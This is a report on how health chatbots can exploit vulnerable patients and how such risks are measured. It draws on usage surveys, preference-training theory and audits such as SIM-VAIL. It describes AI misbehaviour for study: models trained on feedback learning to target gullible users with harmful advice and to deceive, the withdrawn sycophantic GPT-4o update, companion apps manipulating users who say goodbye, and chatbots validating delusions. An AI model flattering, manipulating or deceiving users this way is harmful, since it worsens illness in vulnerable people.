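# How health chatbots can exploit vulnerable patients, and how this can be tested and prevented

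## Health chatbots, vulnerable patients and what exploitation means

A health chatbot is any conversational AI system that people use for medical or mental-health questions, whether or not its maker built it for that. Hundreds of millions of people now use one every week, some of them while frightened, in pain, confused or mentally ill, and their condition can change how an answer affects them. Suppose someone asks about a mole and the chatbot replies, "That sounds harmless, and you don't need to worry." A healthy person feels relieved and goes to bed. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose illness drives them to seek reassurance repeatedly, feels relieved for a few minutes, then doubts whether they described the mole properly and asks again. By three in the morning they have asked forty times, and each reply, even if medically correct, has made the next question more likely.

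Nobody at the company that runs the chatbot wanted this, but the product still influenced the person by acting on their illness. People disagree about whether to call that "exploitation".

### Four kinds of product

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude answer health questions in the same window as questions about tax or cooking. Some now have a health mode that can draw on medical records and data from watches or fitness apps. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users in January 2026, cautioning that it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees it as a step towards "medical superintelligence".

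ChatGPT Health began as a separate space with its own memory, but users can now bring their connected health data into any ChatGPT conversation. When OpenAI made the health mode generally available to US adults in July, it reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 70% of the early testers' health conversations had taken place outside that space. A safeguard that existed only in the health mode would have missed most of those conversations.

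Dedicated medical and wellness apps focus almost entirely on health. Woebot, an early example, appeared in 2017 and led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Afu, from the Chinese company Ant Group, is a recent and very large one. The assistant from Amazon's One Medical, a primary care provider, connects patients to clinical care if they display urgent symptoms, according to TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026).

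Companion characters are chatbots with an invented personality, which people talk to for company or entertainment. Their makers generally do not train or test them to provide therapy, but users still confide in them about depression and self-harm. At least one character on the platform Character.AI has presented itself as a licensed therapist.

These labels are a poor guide to risk. In *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, a June 2026 viewpoint, Liu distinguished health products from general chatbots by their sustained interaction about health, their use of personal disclosures and their potential to shape real decisions. But a general assistant has all of these features when someone consults it every night about the same chest pain.

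### Who uses them, and why

In January, OpenAI estimated from an analysis of de-identified conversations that over 230 million people a week asked health and wellness questions, and by July its count had risen to more than 300 million. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) puts the daily number at more than 40 million people. Microsoft counts questions instead of people, and *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, reports over 50 million a day across the company's consumer products, including Bing. A Chinese news report, 紫牛新闻's *蚂蚁阿福最新用户数达1.5亿* (2026), quoted an Ant vice-president as saying that Afu has 150 million users and handles nearly 20 million consultations a day.

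Adding or ranking these numbers makes no sense because they count different things over different periods, and OpenAI's total includes both people who want a healthier routine and people with a worrying lab result. The numbers also come from companies with a product to promote. Independent surveys confirm that using chatbots for health is common, at least in the United States. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found 32% in a smaller sample a few months earlier.

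Disclaimers about diagnosis seem to make little difference to what people ask. Microsoft and OpenAI both say their assistants are not intended to diagnose. Yet a quarter of the adults in the Pew survey use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and Tolmachev and colleagues found that 10.9% of the health questions people asked Copilot were requests to interpret symptoms or test results.

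People use health chatbots partly because a chatbot is available when a doctor is not. Microsoft AI's *Introducing Copilot Health* cites long waits, clinician shortages and uneven access to care. In KFF's poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, rising to 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Among users under 30, 38% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have asked AI about their mental health (30% against 14%), although uninsured Americans are also younger on average, and young people use AI more in general. A West Health-Gallup survey, as reported by HealthDay (2026), found that 14% of recent users had been unable to pay for a doctor's visit and another 27% had not wanted to pay for one. Distance matters too. OpenAI counted more than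 580,000 health messages a week from "hospital deserts", places in the US more than a half-hour's drive from a general hospital.

Lack of access cannot fully explain why people use health chatbots, though. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, against 28% of lower-income adults. KFF's respondents gave speed as a reason most often, and 36% named privacy as a major reason. People who cannot reach a doctor have nobody to correct a bad answer, which matters more for safety than how many of them there are. Answers often go unchecked among users in general, too. Only 42% of the people who had asked AI about their mental health told KFF that they followed up with a professional.

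### Why nobody can check the answers in advance

Most of these products now run on a large language model, a program that calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next in a text. Instead of choosing from a stored list of answers, the chatbot picks one of the likely fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Developers first set the model's billions of internal numbers by having it predict enormous amounts of existing text, then adjust them so that the replies suit a conversation. Because the choice of fragment usually involves some randomness, two people who type the same question may get different advice. Everything earlier in the conversation, including any connected medical record, also affects the probabilities.

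Older rule-based chatbots chose among replies that people had written, and a clinician could read every one before release. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has so many possible 100-fragment replies that the number is about 470 digits long. Nearly all are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to read. Developers therefore test samples, which can miss rare failures. If a dangerous reply came up once in 100,000 health questions, a test of 10,000 questions would probably miss it, but a service that answers 50 million such questions a day would give about 500 dangerous replies daily.

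People without clinical training often cannot judge a medical answer on its merits. Liu called this the "verification gap" and described it as most dangerous for the roughly 80 million Americans with limited health literacy.

### What makes a patient vulnerable

A vulnerability is a lasting or temporary condition or circumstance that makes a person easier to influence, or makes the same chatbot answer more harmful to them than to others. Psychological vulnerabilities affect mood, thought or memory, and include depression, psychosis and dementia as well as ordinary fear and grief. Physical vulnerabilities include pregnancy, frailty, kidney disease and severe pain. The division is rough because pain and exhaustion also weaken a person's judgement.

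Unlike dementia, some vulnerable states are temporary, such as the week spent waiting for a biopsy result or, usually, the confusion that an infection can cause in an old person. Temporary states are harder to design for because they seldom show up in a medical record or an account setting, and a person's state may change between noon and midnight. There are some signs of this in the usage data. Tolmachev and colleagues analysed over half a million Copilot conversations from January 2026 and found that questions about emotions and wellbeing rose from 3.4% of health queries in the daytime to 5.2% at night. Questions about symptoms also became more common at night. On Afu, 16% of consultations come in the small hours, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿福冲上1.5亿用户，健康AI的“国民级”之路是怎么走出来的？* (2026). OpenAI found that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours, but this is weaker evidence than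 it looks because the company defined clinic hours as 8am to 5pm, which leaves fifteen hours of every day outside them. All of these figures record when people ask questions, which is at best weak evidence of how they feel.

Patients can be vulnerable because they are easier to influence or because bad advice would hurt them more. If a chatbot wrongly describes a full dose of ibuprofen as safe for everybody, a clear-headed woman with kidney disease is no more likely than a healthy person to believe it, but the drug may damage her kidneys. The same mistake would do little harm to a man with healthy kidneys whose wife died last week, but he may be much more willing than usual to believe whatever a warm and confident chatbot tells him. People who are suicidal are often vulnerable in both ways.

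The person a chatbot sways can also be different from the person who is harmed. In one in seven of the Copilot conversations about symptoms or managing a condition, the user was asking on behalf of somebody else, often a child, a partner or an ageing parent. A reply might sway a frightened father, for example, and his daughter might then get to hospital too late.

### Exploitation in effect

Exploitation in effect is influence that works through a person's vulnerability and harms them or profits someone else, whether or not anyone intended it. Three conditions have to hold together:

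- the person has a vulnerability;
- the influence works because of it, so that the same words would have had less hold on the person without it;
- the patient comes off worse, or somebody else gains.

The obsessive patient with the mole meets all of them. The woman with kidney disease does not, because she believed the chatbot for the same reasons anyone would. What happened to her is serious, and a developer should prevent it, but it is an error with unusually bad consequences rather than exploitation.

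The condition about gain also covers ordinary sales. A pharmacist who sells an inhaler to a man with asthma profits from his illness, but the man buys it because it helps him, and he would agree to the sale when calm. It would start to look like exploitation if he were struggling to breathe and the pharmacist used his panic to sell him the most expensive model. The condition about influence is the main one that separates exploitation from an ordinary sale, and it is also the hardest of the three to prove.

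Ordinary error hits everyone alike. If a model confuses two drugs with similar names, it will do so for the calm and the desperate at about the same rate. That suggests a measurement. The risk difference is the rate of harmful behaviour towards vulnerable users minus the rate towards otherwise similar users without the vulnerability:

risk difference = rate (vulnerable users) − rate (comparison users)

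If a chatbot gives harmful replies in 4 of every 100 conversations with both vulnerable users and otherwise similar users, the risk difference is zero and the fault affects both groups equally. If the rate is 12 in 100 for vulnerable users and 4 in 100 for the others, the difference is 8 percentage points, or 8,000 additional harmful conversations among 100,000 vulnerable users who have one conversation each. The groups need to be otherwise similar because, if the vulnerable users are also older and ask harder questions, the difference may reflect age and question difficulty as well as illness. Researchers can avoid this by having a language model play the same user twice, once with the illness and once without.

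How the tester scores a reply matters just as much. The reassuring sentence about the mole is identical for both users, so a scorer who looks only at the wording will find no difference. The scorer also has to consider how that reply, and the thirty-nine before it, would affect this particular user. Someone with clinical knowledge therefore has to decide in advance which behaviour is harmful given the user's condition.

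A risk difference is good evidence of something other than ordinary error, but it does not identify the cause. The ibuprofen advice would also produce one, because it is harmful to kidney patients and mostly harmless to others. To call a result exploitation in effect, a tester also has to show from the conversations that the influence worked because of the patient's vulnerability. A product can also be unsafe with a risk difference of zero, for example if it harms 30% of vulnerable patients and 30% of everyone else.

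### Whether exploitation requires intent

Many people will object that exploitation requires an exploiter. In ordinary speech and much of moral philosophy, exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, which seems to require a person who sees the advantage and takes it. A language model has no use for money, and its developers may have been trying to help. On this view, the obsessive patient used a badly designed product. Calling that exploitation treats a careless engineer like a con man, and it probably makes the engineer less willing to listen.

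Patient safety work focuses on harm and prevention rather than intent. When a nurse gives ten times the right dose, the hospital investigates how much harm it did and how to prevent it from happening again, even if the nurse meant well. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, takes a similar approach to chatbots. TechTarget reported that ECRI named their misuse the biggest health technology hazard of 2026. Its concern was false, misleading or biased information reaching patients, regardless of anyone's motives. Some laws also consider effects. For example, the European Union's AI Act has a ban on exploiting vulnerabilities that covers a system's effect as well as its objective.

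The disagreement over whether exploitation requires intent is partly about the purpose of the word. Intent, or at least knowledge, is needed to assign blame but not to protect future patients. The objection is right that a company that had no idea its product was hurting obsessive patients has done something less bad than one that knew. Outsiders can rarely establish what a company intended, but they can estimate a risk difference from conversations with the product. The qualifier "in effect" keeps the term from implying bad faith until a company has seen such an estimate and changed nothing, since it can then no longer plead ignorance.

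## How training for approval and repeat use works against fragile users

A chatbot can come to treat fragile people worse than everyone else without anyone at the company planning it. This can happen through preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that are rated highly by people or by a second model imitating their ratings. It can also happen through rewarding a product for keeping people in the conversation and bringing them back.

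### How preference training works

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to imitate examples of good answers. Preference training comes next, typically in four steps:

1. The developer gives the model a question, for example about a mole, and has it write several answers.
2. People rate the answers or choose the better of two. They may be paid raters, or users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.
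3. People cannot rate millions of answers, so the developer trains a second model to predict their ratings. This reward model turns any answer into a number, the reward.
4. The developer adjusts the chatbot's internal numbers so that answers with a high reward become more likely and answers with a low reward less likely. Then the cycle starts again.

Developers seldom train a model on users' approval alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness and safety among the factors the company considers, along with whether users like the answer. The weight a developer gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

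For most health questions, approval is a decent guide to whether an answer is good. Someone who asks whether to take a tablet with food will be happiest with the correct answer. But a rating reflects how a person feels just after reading, and illness or fear can change what feels good at that moment. A thumbs-up from the obsessive patient with the mole reflects the relief but not the doubt that follows. A woman who dreads a biopsy may approve of a chatbot that tells her the biopsy can wait a few months, and her rating will stay positive even if the lump turns out to be cancer.

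### Why training can single out a small group

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users and can give each of them an honest reply or a flattering one. Ninety-eight users rate the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The other two are fragile, and they rate the honest reply 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. The numbers are invented, but they show what training for approval would favour:

| What the chatbot does | Calculation | Average rating |
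|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | (98 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3) ÷ 100 | 0.790 |
| Flatters everyone | (98 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9) ÷ 100 | 0.606 |
| Flatters only the two fragile users | (98 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.9) ÷ 100 | 0.802 |

If the model cannot tell the users apart, training strongly favors honesty, and the preferences of the 98 protect the other two. If it can tell them apart, training rewards it for flattering the fragile users while staying honest with the rest. This raises the average rating by only 0.012, which a manager would see as an increase in satisfaction. The small gain can still affect training because flattery triples the rating within the fragile users' own conversations, and once the model can distinguish those conversations, the other users' ratings no longer discourage flattery there.

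The model can score higher by flattering a user even when it is not certain that the user is fragile. Let p be the probability, given the conversation so far, that the user is fragile. Flattery scores 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) on average and honesty scores 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p), so flattery scores higher whenever p is above 0.25. At that threshold, three of every four people the model flattered would be ordinary users. Since only 2% of users are fragile, a clue would need to be about sixteen times as common among them as among other users to raise p that far. A remark such as "you're the only one I can talk to" might be enough, and a stored history of such remarks would be stronger evidence.

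### The 2024 experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this strategy would emerge from training on its own. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had language models play the users and rate its replies. They trained it directly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, without a separate reward model. In the therapy scenario, the simulated users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing.

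The researchers first made every user "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful replies. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging violence, theft and drug use. The researchers then made the therapy scenario more realistic by mixing in users who rewarded good advice. The gameable users had background descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while advising the other 98% appropriately. It still did so when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

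When the researchers had a similar model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always described the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading it would have been a poor way to detect the harm.

Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on public safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in several settings. In a travel-booking scenario, however, the model trained this way deceptively discouraged users from booking at all, instead of falsely claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and this is harder to catch. Ordinary tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, also failed to detect the problem. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored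 about the same as the original.

The experiment shows that training can teach a model to find and target a small group of users if they rate harmful replies highly. It cannot show how many real patients rate replies that way, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined the ratings. The therapy conversations were also only one reply long, and a written character description probably gives clearer clues than a real patient's messages. The largest model the team tried had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A more capable model would probably be better at recognising fragile users, although its developer might also have better safeguards.

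### What real ratings show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own values or take over personal decisions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in conversations about relationships and health than in technical ones. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

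In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. The team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more distorting reply higher. These results support the assumption behind the 2024 experiment that some real people approve of replies that may harm them, but they do not show that Claude had learned to pick those people out. The link with thumbs-up ratings is only a correlation, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may simply want to hand over their decisions.

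More than a small minority of users may reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its answers higher and said they were more likely to return than people who used a less flattering one. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. The participants were not an especially vulnerable group. If the 98 ordinary users in the worked example also preferred flattery, training would make the model flatter everybody, even if it could not tell users apart. The same flattery could do far more harm to a patient with psychosis than to a healthy person who was wrong about an argument.

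### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company soon found that the new version was too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days after the release began, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

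The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its longer account, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

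Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, and it relied on the users' response and released the update. Asking users whether they liked the model was a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people tend to rate a more flattering model higher. OpenAI later called the decision wrong and promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

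This is the clearest public case of approval ratings helping to push a widely used chatbot towards harmful agreement, but it rests on OpenAI's early account of its own mistake. Several changes went out together, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI also did not report whether vulnerable users received worse replies than others. The case therefore supports the claim that approval can reward the wrong thing, but not the claim that vulnerable users are targeted.

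### How people become dependent on a chatbot

Thumbs-up ratings apply to single answers, but companies also care whether people come back, and many companion apps earn more when people use them longer. A product that keeps people coming back can leave some users emotionally dependent, so that they rely on the chatbot for comfort so heavily that they suffer without it, or it replaces other people and better help.

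Several features could encourage this. A chatbot is available at four in the morning, when friends and therapists usually aren't. It may remember a painful history, so the patient doesn't have to repeat it, but this also makes it harder to start over with someone else. Most chatbots respond warmly and patiently however often the user returns, and some discourage the user from leaving. These effects all seem plausible, but the evidence is much better for some features than for others.

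In one of the first large trials of extended chatbot use, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). Over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages, they measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whatever their condition. This is a correlation, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it could not show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

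A larger British trial did find that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a model behaved as if it wanted a relationship with its user, for example by using humour, simulating emotion and talking about itself. They added a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken this behaviour. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one of five settings and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

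People initially found the friendlier versions more engaging than the colder ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. The friendlier versions made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also studied in addiction research. They estimated that one additional person developed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. A month of using the friendlier chatbot made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health.

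These effects are modest, and the sample came from the general population, so the trial does not show how a severely depressed person would respond. But unlike dependence scores from simulated conversations, the effects were measured in real people over time, and random assignment means that the chatbot's manner caused them. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting because the most intense version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from neutral to that peak. Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but over four weeks its memory mostly had no effect on attachment or wellbeing.

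The trial is also relevant to preference training, because developers often collect ratings after a single interaction, when a relationship-seeking chatbot is most appealing. A company that relied on those ratings would overestimate how much people will like the product a month later and learn nothing about how hard they will find it to stop using it.

### Replies that discourage people from leaving

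People often say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving, especially after a long conversation, which gives the chatbot a last chance to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was time to go, and the researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. Some implied that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the companion by going. Others hinted at something interesting without revealing it, or described physically stopping the user from leaving.

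The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no such replies. The audit does not show whether the companies instructed the models to reply this way or the models learned to in training. Flourish's result suggests that a companion app can work without such replies.

To test whether these replies keep people talking, the team had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the neutral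 one.

Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra time, and many people also kept replying out of politeness. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that De Freitas and colleagues read closely, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Because the team assigned the replies at random, the experiment shows that manipulative goodbyes cause longer conversations, but not that they cause dependence or harm. An extra minute and a half matters little to a healthy adult, but a lonely patient who feels responsible for the companion's feelings and goes through this every night may lose a good deal of sleep.

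### What surveys add

Surveys reach far more people than trials do, but they are worse at separating cause from effect. A Gallup survey published in November 2026 covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

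Following the same people over time gives somewhat better evidence of cause. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) described a twelve-month study of more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries, in which lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots and people who increased their use later tended to feel worse. The study accounted for major events such as a break-up or a move. The findings make it more believable that loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other, but they are not proof, because someone whose depression is slowly getting worse might both use a chatbot more and feel more alone. The headline's claim that a chatbot "will just make you lonelier" goes further than the study supports.

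### When a service changes or closes

A company can alter or withdraw a chatbot overnight, and a dependent user has no say in it. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported reactions resembling grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. The end of the British trial came closest to an experiment on losing access to a chatbot. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. When offered the chance to say goodbye to the model, which took a little extra time, 44% did so. These people had known the end date from the start and had talked to the chatbot for only a few minutes a day. A patient who has confided in a companion every night for a year may take its disappearance much harder.

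Withdrawing a harmful version can therefore hurt some of the users it was harming. OpenAI's faulty update was in use for only a few days, so few users could have become attached to it. If it had stayed in use for a year, removing it would have been just as necessary but more painful for them, which is a good reason to catch such faults early.

### Whether companionship can help isolated patients

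A chatbot may be much better than silence for a housebound patient who goes days without speaking to anyone. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes research in which using the app eased loneliness, and De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar result, which they attribute to users feeling heard. In a survey of companion users by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), many reported comfort, confidence and good advice, although more than a third said their companion agreed with them too much. Satisfied users are more likely to keep using a product and so to appear in such a survey, but their reports of benefit are unlikely to all be mistaken.

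The British trial found no lasting benefit on average, and people who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. But most participants were not especially isolated. If a companion helped only one person in fifty, the average would barely change, just as harm to two users in a hundred barely changes an average rating. A trial that recruited isolated patients and compared a companion with their usual care would be more informative than another survey of the general public.

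Even a clear benefit would not justify every feature of these products. A patient can get comfort from a chatbot that disagrees when it should, encourages contact with other people and doesn't try to prolong the conversation when the patient says goodnight.

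## How supportive replies can worsen a mental illness

Agreeable replies do most people little harm, but many psychiatric conditions include a habit of thought or behaviour that keeps the illness going, and a kind reply can strengthen it. Examples include repeated checking in obsessive-compulsive disorder and withdrawal from other people in depression. When this happens repeatedly in a conversation, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) call it a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. The illness shapes what the user writes, the chatbot's seemingly supportive reply strengthens the process that keeps the user ill, and the user's next message is a little worse.

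### Reassurance in obsessive-compulsive disorder

The patient who kept asking about a mole was trying to get rid of doubt. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts and find uncertainty very hard to bear. Some check or clean instead of asking for reassurance, and many do all three. Suppose a man with OCD felt a bump while driving home and now fears he hit a cyclist. A chatbot tells him he almost certainly hit a pothole. He writes that the radio was on, and it assures him that he would have felt the impact anyway. He asks whether a glancing blow might feel like a pothole, and the chatbot suggests looking at the local news, which gives him something new to check.

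Because each answer brings brief relief, he learns that asking gets rid of the fear. The urge to ask then comes back sooner, and he never finds out that the fear would have faded without an answer. A therapist might answer once and then point out the pattern: "This sounds like the doubt again, and another answer from me will only help for a few minutes." In exposure and response prevention, an established psychological treatment for OCD, the patient faces the feared situation on purpose without performing the ritual. This man might drive the same road without turning back to check. With practice, he learns that he can live with uncertainty.

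In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer of the study pointed out that people who don't know how OCD works usually offer reassurance, and asked whether a chatbot should have to do better. Weilnhammer and colleagues replied that it should, because a chatbot is available to millions of people at any hour and many of them treat it as an authority.

### Agreement in psychosis

People with psychosis partly lose touch with reality. They may find personal meaning in neutral events, suspect hidden threats and settle on one explanation when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that the man in the flat below coughs whenever she walks into her kitchen. The chatbot replies that this sounds unsettling and that she is observant. When she writes that he must be listening through the pipes, the chatbot encourages her to trust her instincts and suggests writing down the time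 of every cough. A week later she has forty entries, which she takes as proof that he is listening.

The chatbot praised her perception without ever claiming that the neighbour was spying. It also gave her a task that could only produce evidence for her suspicion, because nobody writes down the times when they walked into the kitchen and heard nothing. A friend would probably have expressed some doubt. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) explains, based on cognitive models of psychosis, that an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion when it meets uncritical agreement instead of other people's ordinary scepticism.

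Grandiose ideas can grow in the same way, for example when a chatbot agrees that the user sees patterns others miss. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), the delusions in the cases reported so far have more often been grandiose than threatening.

A clinician would take the woman's fear seriously without accepting her explanation for it. They might say that feeling watched at home must be exhausting, ask how she is sleeping, explore with her what else could explain the coughing, and arrange an assessment. Flatly contradicting her would probably end the conversation. The same reviewer noted that therapy for psychosis is designed to work on whatever causes the distress and disability, not to challenge beliefs as such. Validating the emotion and explaining that unusual experiences are common are both central to it. A chatbot can do harm when it validates the belief as well.

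Too much alarm can also be harmful. Some people who have recovered from psychosis become so afraid of a relapse that they monitor every change in mood, and this anxiety can make a relapse more likely. A chatbot that responded to each odd experience with an urgent warning might harm them.

### Encouragement in mania

In mania, a person feels unusually confident and energetic, sleeps little and makes big decisions quickly. Chatbot enthusiasm that helps an ordinary entrepreneur can harm this person. If they describe a business idea at four in the morning, the chatbot may praise it, draft a resignation letter and write a plan for spending the family's savings. Each document makes the scheme feel more real, and the excitement keeps the person awake longer, which can intensify the mania.

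A clinician would try to protect the patient's sleep and delay anything that is hard to reverse, because debt or a lost job would outlast the episode. They might say, "If it's a great idea, it will still be one in a month." They would also ask about medication and, if the patient agreed, involve somebody the patient trusts.

### Shared hopelessness and exclusive attachment

A depressed person may write that nothing will ever improve and that they only make life harder for others. A chatbot that mirrors their mood may reply that it makes sense to see no way forward and that it's fine to cancel their weekend plans. To the patient, this seems like a calm outside opinion confirming that things are hopeless. Staying at home also removes the visits and small successes that might have contradicted that belief, so the next message is bleaker.

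A clinician would acknowledge the pain but treat the hopelessness as part of the illness. They would ask directly about suicidal thoughts and agree with the patient on one small activity, perhaps a short walk with a friend, because people with depression often regain motivation only after they start doing things.

Insecure attachment, which is not itself an illness, is a lasting fear of abandonment that leads people to test their relationships and repeatedly ask whether the other person still cares. A chatbot that promises never to leave, or agrees that only it understands them, relieves this fear immediately. It also makes friends and partners, who get tired and cross, look worse by comparison. A therapist stays warm but keeps limits, such as ending sessions on time and going on holiday. The patient gradually learns that a relationship can survive a gap or a disagreement, and practises raising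 worries with the people concerned. A chatbot that is always available and never disagrees gives the patient no chance to learn this.

### How SIM-VAIL tested nine chatbots

Weilnhammer and colleagues built an automated test called SIM-VAIL to find out whether chatbots fall into these loops. One language model plays the user, the chatbot under test replies, and another model scores the conversation. The researchers gave each simulated user one of the five vulnerabilities described above and one of six intents. The user might want the chatbot to:

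- confirm a distorted belief;
- give reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something;
- become a companion to depend on;
- play down symptoms;
- approve of a risky action or help to plan it;
- treat suffering or an extreme mood as admirable.

Combining five vulnerabilities with six intents gave 30 user profiles. Each profile was used in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The chatbots were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B.

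Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to steer each conversation towards the user's intent without ever stating it, and not to ask for methods of self-harm, violence or crime. A chatbot therefore could not do well just by refusing obviously forbidden requests. Each conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if Claude judged that the chatbot had failed. The median length was eight exchanges.

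Claude Opus 4.5 scored each whole conversation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the 6,329 exchanges one at a time. Three psychiatrists on the team had chosen 13 dimensions of mental-health risk in advance. Two were general measures of how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was and the therapeutic quality of its replies. The other eleven covered enabling self-harm, flattery, reinforcing distorted beliefs, enabling risky actions, feeding avoidance or reassurance-seeking, encouraging dependence, playing down symptoms, glorifying illness, unsafe medical advice, harm to others, and stigma. Most of the main results use the score for concerning behaviour, which runs from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

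### Which users received the worst replies

Simulated users with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies, followed by those with depression or insecure attachment, and then those with OCD. Replies were most concerning when users glorified an extreme state, sought dependence or wanted help with a risky action, and least concerning when they wanted reassurance.

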